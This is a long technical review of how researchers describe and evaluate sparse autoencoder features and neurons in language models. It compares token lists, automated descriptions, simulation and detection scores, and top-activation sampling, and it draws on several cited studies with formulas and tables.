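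For a feature that fires mostly on "the" in mathematical text, a list of the tokens it makes more likely is more informative than a list of the tokens it fires on. The feature promotes nouns such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem", which often follow "the" in such text. A narrower feature for machine-learning prose promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". But someone who saw only "denominator" and "theorem" would probably guess that the first feature fires on mathematical terms, not on the word before them.

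Whether a feature fires on a word can depend on just one neighbouring word. A blog post from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, discusses a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". It can also depend on the type of document. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on "lock" in program code but not in the sentence "He turned the lock on the door." A list with "lock" at the top is correct for this feature but would mislead most readers.

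The simplest remedy is to show the passages. Five excerpts of algebra with "the" highlighted would make the pattern obvious, but only if the corpus also contained other kinds of text. One Neuronpedia page, for a feature in a small DeepSeek model, describes the feature as "the" in phrases that involve mathematical properties or equations. All the passages shown come from a collection of mathematics problems, so a feature that fired on every "the" in English would produce the same page.

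Passages also take time to read. Five excerpts of 64 tokens for each of 4,096 features come to 1.3 million tokens, about as much text as ten novels. Researchers therefore give the passages to a language model and ask for a short description of each feature.

### How automated descriptions are written and scored

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern for this work. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model. With details from *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the procedure runs as follows:

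1. Run the model over a large body of text and keep the five 64-token excerpts that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 the tokens with their activations and ask what the neuron responds to. If the neuron is active on fewer than 20% of tokens, show only the tokens with non-zero activations, so that long runs of zeros don't swamp the rest.
3. Give a second model, the simulator, the description and some text without activations. The simulator predicts a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token.
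4. Compute the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_j$ and the real ones $a_j$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j (a_j-\bar a)(\hat a_j-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\hat a_j-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations. A score near 0 means the description did not help predict them.

The text in step 3 usually consists of five excerpts with very high activations and five random ones, and this mixture inflates the scores of descriptions that are too broad. Suppose someone describes the mathematical feature as "the word 'the'". In a hypothetical test, each of the ten excerpts contains "the" four times, and the feature fires equally on the 20 occurrences in the mathematical excerpts and nowhere else. The simulator predicts activation on all 40. Half of its positive predictions are wrong, yet the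 correlation is 0.70. The penalty would be even smaller for a rarer word. Random excerpts hardly ever contain "stop", so a description that omitted "don't" and "won't" could score close to 1. EleutherAI's post criticizes the method more generally for rewarding descriptions that cover the text that activates a feature while doing too little to penalize them for also covering other text.

OpenAI reports in its summary that the vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly. Over 1,000 reached a score of 0.8, but OpenAI called most of the neurons they described "not very interesting". People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

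Bricken and colleagues later sampled text from the whole range of a feature's activations, because the older mixture mainly tests whether the simulator can tell a very strong activation from zero. They also gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, descriptions written from activating text and asked it to tell the tokens each feature promotes from random ones. Claude was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that sampling across the range has since become typical, as have descriptions of only 10 to 20 tokens.

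A short description can lose the context just as a list does. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two tests that show this. In fuzzing, a model judges whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. In detection, it judges whether the passage as a whole activates the feature, with nothing highlighted. One description scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because it was specific about the tokens but vague about where they had to appear. The score depends heavily on the test, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices made in the pipeline.

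None of these tests measures whether the model uses the feature in the way the description suggests. Bills and colleagues had a stricter score for that, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, $s(x)$, and compares the model's output probabilities before and after:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,n{=}s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,n{=}\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

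Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output for text $x$, and JSD measures the difference between two probability distributions. The denominator measures how much the output differs from $m(x)$ when the neuron is fixed at its average activation, $\mu$. A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 means they preserve it no better than the average activation does. Computing this score takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable stand-in.

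### Testing descriptions against behaviour

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, doubted the correlation. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that GPT-4 had supposedly explained best, those with scores of at least 0.8. They then treated each description as a strict claim that the neuron fires on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

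For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence containing each one, to test whether the neuron fired on those sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fit the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and threw out the invalid and ambiguous ones.

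On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the items that fitted its description, and only 50% of the items it fired on fitted the description. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and one labelled "color-related words" responded to "violet" but not "magenta". The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for random pairings of neurons and descriptions. The descriptions therefore contained real information but were too unreliable to guide decisions about the model.

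The standard was strict because any activation above zero counted as firing, so a faint response to an unrelated word was as much of an error as a strong one. Huang and colleagues also report that F1 barely correlated with GPT-4's score (−0.1), but every neuron in the sample had scored 0.8 or more, so this is weak evidence about the score in general.

Their explanation of how a high score can go with a bad description is convincing, though. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". If a fraction $p$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts exposes the mistake is

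$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

When $p$ is one in a thousand, the mistake goes unnoticed 99.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues would catch it because they deliberately wrote sentences containing "2001".

Their second experiment tested neurons' causal effect on the model's output. The model reads "The year after 2000 is", and the researchers record a neuron's activation. The model then reads "The year after 2023 is", with the recorded activation replacing the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 27% of the GPT-4 descriptions. They also swapped the activations of groups of neurons, starting with the highest-scoring neurons whose descriptions matched the concept.

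On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as groups chosen at random. Numbers were the exception, but even there they had far less effect than groups of neurons that fired strongly on words for the concept and weakly on other words. Huang and colleagues found no single neuron that changed the answer by itself.

This result could mean that the descriptions were wrong or that a single neuron is too small a unit to have a describable effect. Huang and colleagues suspect the latter. But some groups of neurons did have a strong effect, and selecting neurons by their descriptions failed to find them. The comparison somewhat favours the other selection method, which used activations on the test sentences themselves. The study also covers only GPT-4 as it was in 2023 and the neurons of an old model, so its error rates shouldn't be applied to SAE features described by current models.

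### Descriptions that change when they fail

Bills and colleagues had already raised the scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Han and colleagues turned this into a full procedure, SAGE, with GPT-5 in every role. GPT-5 first writes four candidate descriptions from ten activating excerpts. For each candidate, it writes a sentence that ought to activate the feature, and the program measures whether the sentence does. GPT-5 then accepts the candidate, rejects it, rewrites it, or keeps it and tries another sentence. Several candidates can survive, so a feature that responds to two unrelated patterns can have two descriptions.

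Neuronpedia described one feature as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't". If the original examples all contained "can't", they could not have shown whether the feature also responded to other contractions.

Han and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's descriptions with SAGE's on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. Sentences written from Neuronpedia's descriptions activated the feature 30% of the time, averaged over the twelve layers, compared with 59% for SAGE's. Accuracy at predicting activations on existing text rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The prediction result is better evidence, because SAGE accepts a description precisely when sentences written from it activate the feature, which is what the first test measures.

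Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, also test each description on 12 prompts written to activate the feature and 12 similar ones written not to. The first description of one feature was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting, but testing showed that the feature responded to informal French. The program never settled on one description for another feature, so it marked that feature as having several meanings.

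Their headline result is weaker evidence than these cases because up to four revisions competed against each original description. With four revisions and an original that were all equally good, a revision would win 80% of the time by chance. A revision won for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

Other researchers ask whether a feature's description helps predict something beyond the feature itself. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turned features into hypotheses about how two classes of text differ, then checked whether a judge model told the classes apart better after reading each hypothesis. Only 45% of hypotheses from single features gave a significant improvement, compared with 90% from groups of related features.

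### The reply from those who keep lists

The describing model's mistakes can be hard to spot in a fluent sentence. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) compared five ways of asking for a description of the same neuron. Four produced some version of "words ending in 'amy'", but the fifth produced "adjectives related to texture", perhaps because the examples included words like "creamy". Anyone looking at the tokens themselves would have seen the "amy" pattern. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) warns that the GPT-3.5 descriptions it relies on are often inaccurate and that the top activating tokens may give more insight.

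Scoring doesn't necessarily catch such mistakes. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that if the same model writes the description and simulates the activations, the same error can affect both steps and the description can still score high. Bills and colleagues found that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, which makes a wholesale failure of this kind unlikely.

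Written descriptions can also be vague. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask what anyone should conclude from "mentions of pizza and related food items", which may or may not include pasta or flour. They suggest that a programming language might be a better medium than English. People who prefer lists can propose a simpler alternative, the list itself, since a token is either on it or not. Neuronpedia has addressed part of the wording problem. Since May 2025, one of its description methods has shown the describing model the tokens that the feature promotes and told it to leave out phrases like "phrases related to".

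SAGE's corrections support both sides of this argument. Neuronpedia described one feature as mentions of land-based habitats, ecosystems, animals or planets, but testing showed that it responds to the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. Another feature's description changed from "Java exceptions" to the string "IllegalArgument". In both cases, a top-token list would very likely have given the better answer from the start. The tests on "lock", however, supported including context.

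An odd token did once help Bricken and colleagues interpret a feature. They had three features for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, and couldn't see what set one of them apart. Their first clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They suspected that the feature responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, and decoding its top examples supported this. A summary such as "base64 strings" would have omitted the clue, but they still needed the surrounding text to confirm the idea.

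Testing a token list doesn't require a written description either. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, make token lists directly from a model's weights and then switch features off to see whether the listed tokens' scores fall. They first select features whose top ten tokens belong together in spelling and meaning. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, switching off one of these features changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparable feature did. But only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models passed the selection. The rest may have lists of promoted tokens with no clear theme to test.

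### Which of these claims are empirical

We can measure how much a list loses by ignoring context for each feature. As a baseline, Bills and colleagues used a lookup table that predicts a token's average activation wherever the token appears. For the invented "the" test, such a table would score 0.70, the same as the context-free description, because correlation ignores the overall size of the predictions. If a table scores close to 1 on varied text, the feature's triggers depend almost entirely on single tokens, and an input-based list with scores leaves out very little. A low score on text where the feature often fires is a good reason to look at the passages.

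How often written descriptions are wrong is also an empirical question, and the answer will change as the describing models improve. The claim that lists keep the evidence visible is empirical too, if it means that readers will notice an odd token and draw the right conclusion. Experiments on models can't establish that, because it depends on how people read the lists. The complaint that descriptions hide the evidence is about page design, since a page can print the description, the tokens and the passages together.

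Whether a summary must predict behaviour to count as an explanation depends on the standard applied. A rough guess is enough for choosing which of 4,096 features to study first, and Huang and colleagues accept that GPT-4's descriptions can be useful for exploring hypotheses. But before editing the model based on a description, a researcher needs to know that changing the feature will have the expected effect.

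## Whether the top items represent the whole feature

Top-token lists and sets of activating examples usually come from a feature's strongest activations, but readers tend to take them as descriptions of the whole feature. People who trust the top items argue that strong activations affect the model most and that weak ones may be noise. Critics answer that a feature can respond most strongly to one thing and more weakly to several others.

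### What twenty examples can establish

Suppose a feature fires at 10,000 places in a corpus, and the 20 strongest activations all fall on legal terms. A researcher labels the feature "legal terms". Two fractions measure how good the label is:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{places where the label fits and the feature fires}}{\text{places where the label fits}}$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{places where the label fits and the feature fires}}{\text{places where the feature fires}}$$

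The label "legal terms" has low precision if the feature fails to fire on many legal terms, and low recall if the feature also fires on other things. Huang and colleagues measured both for neuron descriptions that GPT-4 wrote.

If a feature fires in 10,000 places and its top 20 examples are all legal terms, those examples guarantee only that the label "legal terms" covers at least 0.2% of the places where the feature fires. This share is the label's recall. If the corpus contains 12,000 legal terms and the feature fires on 3,000 of them, the label's recall is 30%, and its precision, the share of legal terms on which the feature fires, is 25%. The top 20 would look the same for a feature that fires on every legal term and nothing else.

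Twenty places would be enough to support the label if the researcher had picked them at random from the 10,000 and found only legal terms. With a recall of $r$, the chance of 20 legal terms in a row is $r^{20}$, which is below 5% for any recall under 86%. The top 20 don't support the label in the same way, because how strongly the feature activates may depend on what the text is about.

Even when weighted by strength, the top items can make up only a small share of a feature's total activation. For example, if the top 20 activations are all 10 and the other 9,980 are all 1, the top 20 contribute 200 of 10,180, or about 2%.

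### The BERT neuron that changed with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how badly top examples can mislead. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, without training it further. The datasets were Quora questions, Wikipedia passages prepared for a question-answering task, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's final layer gives each sentence one activation for each of 768 neurons. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences in a dataset with the highest activations.

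The top sentences for neuron 221 suggested a clear label in each of three datasets, but none of the labels fitted the other two datasets. On the Quora questions, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs such as "Angel" and "Mad World", so the neuron seemed to detect song titles. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

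To find out how common this was, they had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or random ones. Some of the sets came from random directions in the 768-dimensional space instead of neurons.

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
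|---|---|---|---|
| The top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| The top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| A random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four datasets, the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns.

The result for random directions is arguably a more serious problem than neuron 221. The top sentences for random directions shared a pattern as often as those for neurons, even though there is no reason to think the model uses a direction chosen at random. A coherent top list is therefore poor evidence that a researcher has found a meaningful unit.

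Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes:

- **The datasets are idiosyncratic.** Each one occupies its own region of BERT's space, and a simple linear classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which dataset it came from. The far end of a direction therefore lies among different kinds of sentence in each dataset.
- **Similar sentences sit close together.** The ten sentences furthest along a direction are often near neighbours, so they share a subject even if the direction has nothing to do with it. In line with this, top sentences with a visible pattern resembled one another about as closely as near neighbours do more often than top sentences without one.
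- **People see patterns that aren't there.** One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25.

A few odd sentences also took up many of the top places. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from all the others filled 48% of the neurons' top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten of 56 neurons. Outliers don't fully explain the illusion, though, because it persisted without the most distant 10% of sentences.

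Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a better method than reading the top ten. They split each dataset into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. If a token's frequency were unrelated to activation, it would rise or fall steadily across the five groups only 1.7% of the time (2 of 120 possible orders). In any single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% did so in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce.

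Some neurons have a stable relation to some tokens, but most trends found in one dataset do not hold in the others. The tokens with the most stable trends were quotation marks and words like "can", "is" and "are". Of the top 20, "god" is about the only one that would remain after the usual removal of stop words, so an ordinary word cloud would leave out nearly all of the stable relations.

These findings may not carry over fully to SAE features. The study covered one older model and one vector per sentence. A BERT neuron has some activation on every sentence, so every dataset has a top ten for it, even if nothing in the dataset is relevant. An SAE feature is at zero on most text, so a legal feature should stay at zero on a corpus of recipes, and the researcher would get an empty list instead of a misleading one. But a sparse feature can still fire on two unrelated things, and the corpus can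 determine which of them fills the top of the list.

### Neurons tied to one next token

A possible reply is that some neurons are exempt because their meaning lies in the model's weights, which are the same whatever text a researcher uses. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied next-token neurons, which fit this description. The output weights of a next-token neuron closely match one token's vector, so the neuron promotes that token when it fires. Neo and colleagues scored each neuron by its best match in the vocabulary, using the same kind of dot product as vocabulary projection. In GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 highest-scoring neurons from each of the last five layers.

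A neuron matched to "number" has the same output weights, and so promotes the same tokens, whether the corpus consists of pop charts or tax forms. But this doesn't show that the top examples represent everything that activates the neuron.

Neo and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts and kept the 20 (0.2%) that activated each neuron most. They then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are the parts of the model that bring in information from earlier tokens. One head activated the "number" neuron in rankings such as "peaked at number one", and another activated it in phrases like "passport number" and "account number". If the prompts came from music journalism, the top ones would probably all be about chart positions, and a reader wouldn't learn that the neuron also activates in phrases like "passport number".

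They also tested whether the patterns in the top prompts held for new ones. GPT-4 described when each head was active, then used its description to predict the head's activity on ten new prompts. The average score was 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5. The new prompts were also among the neuron's strongest, so the result covers only the top of the range. But the score measures how well GPT-4 described the heads, and a neuron can reliably promote one token even if nobody can describe the heads that activate it.

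The exemption is also narrow. Neo and colleagues studied 200 of the 25,600 neurons in those five layers, less than 1%, and chose them for how well they matched a token.

### Whether similar text activates the feature

For SAE features, researchers have measured precision directly. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, asked how often a feature fires on new text that resembles its activating examples. They call this fraction the feature's sensitivity. It corresponds to the precision of a perfect label, one that describes the examples exactly and covers nothing broader. Their procedure avoids written labels, so that a bad description can't make a good feature look unreliable:

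1. Search 2 million tokens of text for places where the feature fires, and keep the ten tokens on either side of each.
2. Choose 15 of these excerpts: the ten with the highest activations, and five more drawn at random with a preference for stronger activations.
3. Show the excerpts to GPT-4.1 mini, with the activating tokens marked, and have it write new texts that share whatever the examples have in common and vary in the same ways.
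4. Run ten of the new texts through the model and count how many activate the feature.

They tried this on a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, and most of the features they tested did well. Average sensitivity was 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of this size and 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features.

The exceptions matter because a feature page doesn't identify them. Of the features tested, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, which measures how well a model can use a description of the feature to predict where it fires. Among these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, 23 fired on a fifth or fewer, and eight fired on none. Someone reading the top examples for one of those eight would see a clear pattern, but the feature didn't fire on new texts with the same pattern.

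Tian and colleagues had people compare the new texts with the original examples to check whether the new texts were poor matches. The judges, who included at least one of the researchers, didn't know which kind of text they were rating. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

This is good evidence that most of the failures are real, but the count of eight is less certain. In three of the eight cases, the new texts began with the words that should have activated the feature, which may have left the model too little context. Ten texts are also a small sample, and a feature that fires on a quarter of similar texts would fire on none of them about 6% of the time.

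The averages probably make the features look better than they are, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often stopped firing when their examples were cut to short excerpts. This removed about half of the features in the smaller Gemma dictionaries and 79% in the largest. Many of the excluded features may depend on longer context, and a short list of top tokens would be least informative for features that do.

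High sensitivity also doesn't show that the top examples represent the whole feature, because it doesn't measure recall. For example, an SAE feature might fire both on questions about songs and on sentences that open with a date. If the strongest examples are all about songs, the new texts will be too. The feature will fire on them and score 1, even though the test missed the sentences that open with a date.

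### How scores change with the corpus and the examples

Scoring the description on other text might reveal such problems. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much those scores depend on the text used. The study used SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. Its text came from the Pile (a large mixed collection), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia, and GitHub code. To test the effect of the choice of examples, it made five random draws of ten passages from each feature's top 100.

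It reports how stable the scores were as an intraclass correlation, which compares lasting differences between features with changes in the score of a single feature:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. A value near 0 means that a feature's score under one procedure is almost no guide to whether its description would score well under another. The table covers simulation (the correlation score of Bills and colleagues) and detection (the test on whole passages).

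| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Choice of ten passages | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Changing the passages made the scores nearly useless for comparing features, whereas rewording a description hardly affected them. One feature got nearly the same description in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the description had barely changed, the paper attributes the instability to the passages used for scoring.

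Some of the corpus effect may be legitimate, since a feature for programming terms ought to score differently on GitHub and on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. A low ICC can also arise when all features score about the same, because there is then little consistent difference between them to detect, but that can't explain a change of 0.9 in a single feature's score.

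Of the 258 Pythia features that fired in at least one of the four corpora, only 190 fired in all four, so the other 68 would have no list for at least one corpus.

The result for the choice of passages is the most worrying for anyone who relies on top items. Every passage drawn was among the feature's 100 strongest, out of 10,000 in the corpus. If a score changes this much depending on which passages are drawn from the top 1%, one good score is weak evidence about the other 99%.

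### Adding examples from the bottom

One easy improvement is to show examples that don't activate the feature alongside examples that do. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Activation to Intervention*. They trained SAEs on two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using four collections of photographs: two of birds, one of cars, and the more general ImageNet.

For each collection and model, they chose 1,000 features. They showed a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, examples for a feature and then two new photographs, and asked it to pick the one that activated the feature more. The two photographs were similar overall but differed sharply in how much they activated the feature. Each feature had five pairs, so every percentage below is based on 5,000 choices. Guessing would give 50%.

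| Photographs | DINOv3, top only | DINOv3, top and bottom | SigLIP 2, top only | SigLIP 2, top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds | 66.3% | 73.0% | 61.0% | 67.9% |
| CUB (birds) | 64.3% | 70.3% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Cars | 67.4% | 73.2% | 65.5% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet | 74.7% | 76.9% | 71.8% | 73.5% |

Bottom examples helped in all eight settings, by 5 points on average. The gain was largest for the bird photographs, which are all very similar. Ten pictures of birds with pale tails don't show whether the feature responds to the bird, the tail or the paleness. A picture of a dark-tailed bird with zero activation makes the first two less likely.

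The design somewhat favours bottom examples, because every test pair contains one high activation and one low one. Gu and colleagues didn't ask the judge to place photographs from the middle of the range, so the result shows that contrast helps but not whether the top and bottom examples together represent the middle. The judge was also a model, and people might use the extra pictures differently.

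Applying the idea to token lists requires choosing which inactive tokens to show. Most tokens never activate a given SAE feature, so an input-based list has thousands tied at zero. Printing "giraffe" and "Tuesday" under a list of legal terms would not help readers. It is more useful to show tokens that resemble the top ones but don't activate the feature, such as "won't" and "don't" for the feature that fires on "can't".

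### Sampling across activation levels

The standard remedy is to take examples from the whole range of activations. A researcher records every place where the feature fires, divides the range into bands, and draws the same number of examples from each. The invented legal feature, with activations up to 10 and 20 examples from each band, might look like this:

| Activation | Places | Share of all places | Legal terms among 20 examples |
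|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 20 | 0.2% | 20 |
| 6–8 | 180 | 1.8% | 18 |
| 4–6 | 800 | 8% | 12 |
| 2–4 | 3,000 | 30% | 8 |
| 0–2 | 6,000 | 60% | 4 |

A reader who sees all 100 examples together will find 62 legal terms and may conclude that the label is mostly right. That overstates recall, because the narrow top bands supply as many examples as the crowded bottom ones. To correct for this, weight each band by its share of the places:

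$$\hat R=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\hat p_b$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of places in band $b$, $n$ is the total, and $\hat p_b$ is the fraction of that band's examples that fit the label. The estimate is 31%, close to the true 30%.

Someone who thinks strong activations matter more can weight each band by its total activation instead. If each band's midpoint is used as its typical value, the share of the feature's activity that the label describes rises to 42%, which is still less than half.

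This remedy requires someone to read five times as many examples, and the estimate is still rough. With 20 examples per band, the margin of error on the 31% is about 12 percentage points either way, and nearly all of it comes from the two lowest bands. Narrowing it requires judging many more weak activations, which are often the hardest to interpret.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, descriptions based on top examples were concise and specific but missed much of the feature's range, while descriptions based on examples from every level could be too broad. A model that has to cover legal terms, contracts, sports rules and some stray uses of "party" in one phrase may produce "formal language", which fits most of the examples but also a lot of other text. Printing the bands separately, each with its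 own examples, avoids forcing them into one phrase.

### A measurement for a single feature

For any one feature, a researcher can find out whether the top items represent the whole:

1. Write a label from the top items in the usual way, and don't change it afterwards.
2. Record every activation in at least two different corpora, and sample from each band.
3. Have judges who can't see the activations mark which examples fit the label.
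4. Estimate recall in each corpus, once by number of places and once by total activation.
5. Find text that fits the label without looking at the feature's activations, and measure how often the feature fires on it. This gives the precision.

The top items represent the feature if both fractions are high enough for the label's purpose in every corpus. If recall is low, the bands show where the label stops being accurate, and the researcher can print that limit next to the label. For the invented feature, "legal terms" is right about 91% of the time when the activation is above 6, which happens in 2% of the places where the feature fires.

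## Whether a list shows what triggers a feature or what the feature does

A label can correctly describe where a feature fires without explaining what the feature does there. SAE training doesn't require a feature's triggers and effects to involve the same words. People therefore need an input-based list to predict when a feature will fire and an output-based list to steer the model.

### How two correct lists can disagree

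Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Turning it up makes the model write about war. An input-based list would contain commercial words and an output-based list would contain military ones, and both would be correct. A reader would probably need to see both lists to guess that the feature helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

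An SAE feature can differ in this way because its encoder and decoder vectors need not match. Projection usually scores tokens against the decoder vector, and Liu and Deng also score them against the encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$:

$$\text{input scores}=W_E\,\mathbf{e}_i$$

Here $W_E$ holds each token's input vector, the vector with which it enters the model. In a small example without the normalisation, a feature has encoder vector (1, 0) and decoder vector (0, 1). The token "bid" has input vector (3, 0) and output vector (1, 0.5), and "war" has input vector (0, 2) and output vector (0, 4). "Bid" scores 3 on the input side and 0.5 on the output side, while "war" scores 0 and 4, so the two lists have opposite orders.

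The effect of a feature also depends on what the model was already likely to write. If the feature adds $\delta$ to one token's logit and leaves the others alone, that token's probability changes from $p$ to $p'$ according to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{\delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 2 and the model gives "war" a probability of 5% after "a bitter trade" without the feature. The feature raises that to 28%. After "peanut butter and", where "war" might start at one in 100,000, the feature still leaves it below one in 10,000. A feature that promotes "war" everywhere would therefore make the model produce the word mostly where it already fits the context.

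Reading the two lists together as "trade war" is still a guess, because the same lists would fit a feature for news about arms manufacturers. A researcher would have to check whether the feature fires in stories about price competition or weapons contracts.

### Testing descriptions from both sides

Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how well descriptions capture what triggers a feature and how well they capture what the feature does. They took 40 random features from every layer of every SAE they studied: 4,160 from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small. The SAEs ranged in size from about 16,000 to 128,000 features. Some read the residual stream, and others read the MLP, the part of each layer that contains the neurons. They also took 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions.

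For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used a feature's description to generate five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. Each sentence's score was the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens. The description passed if the first five sentences had a higher average score than the other five.

The output test used steering:

1. Give the model an open-ended beginning, such as "I think", and let it write up to 25 tokens with the feature clamped.
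2. Do this with three beginnings and four clamping values, two positive and two negative, to get twelve texts.
3. Make two more sets of twelve by clamping two random features instead.
4. Show GPT-4o mini the description and all three sets, and ask which set fits.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. "Pooled" means one model wrote a single description from the activating examples and both token lists. "Joined" means the three separate descriptions placed one after another.

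| Features | Activating examples | Projection | TokenChange | Pooled | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 SAE, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 SAE, MLP | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 SAE, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
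| Llama 3.1 SAE, MLP | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 | 62.7 / 51.6 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
| GPT-2 SAE, residual stream | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
| GPT-2 SAE, MLP | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

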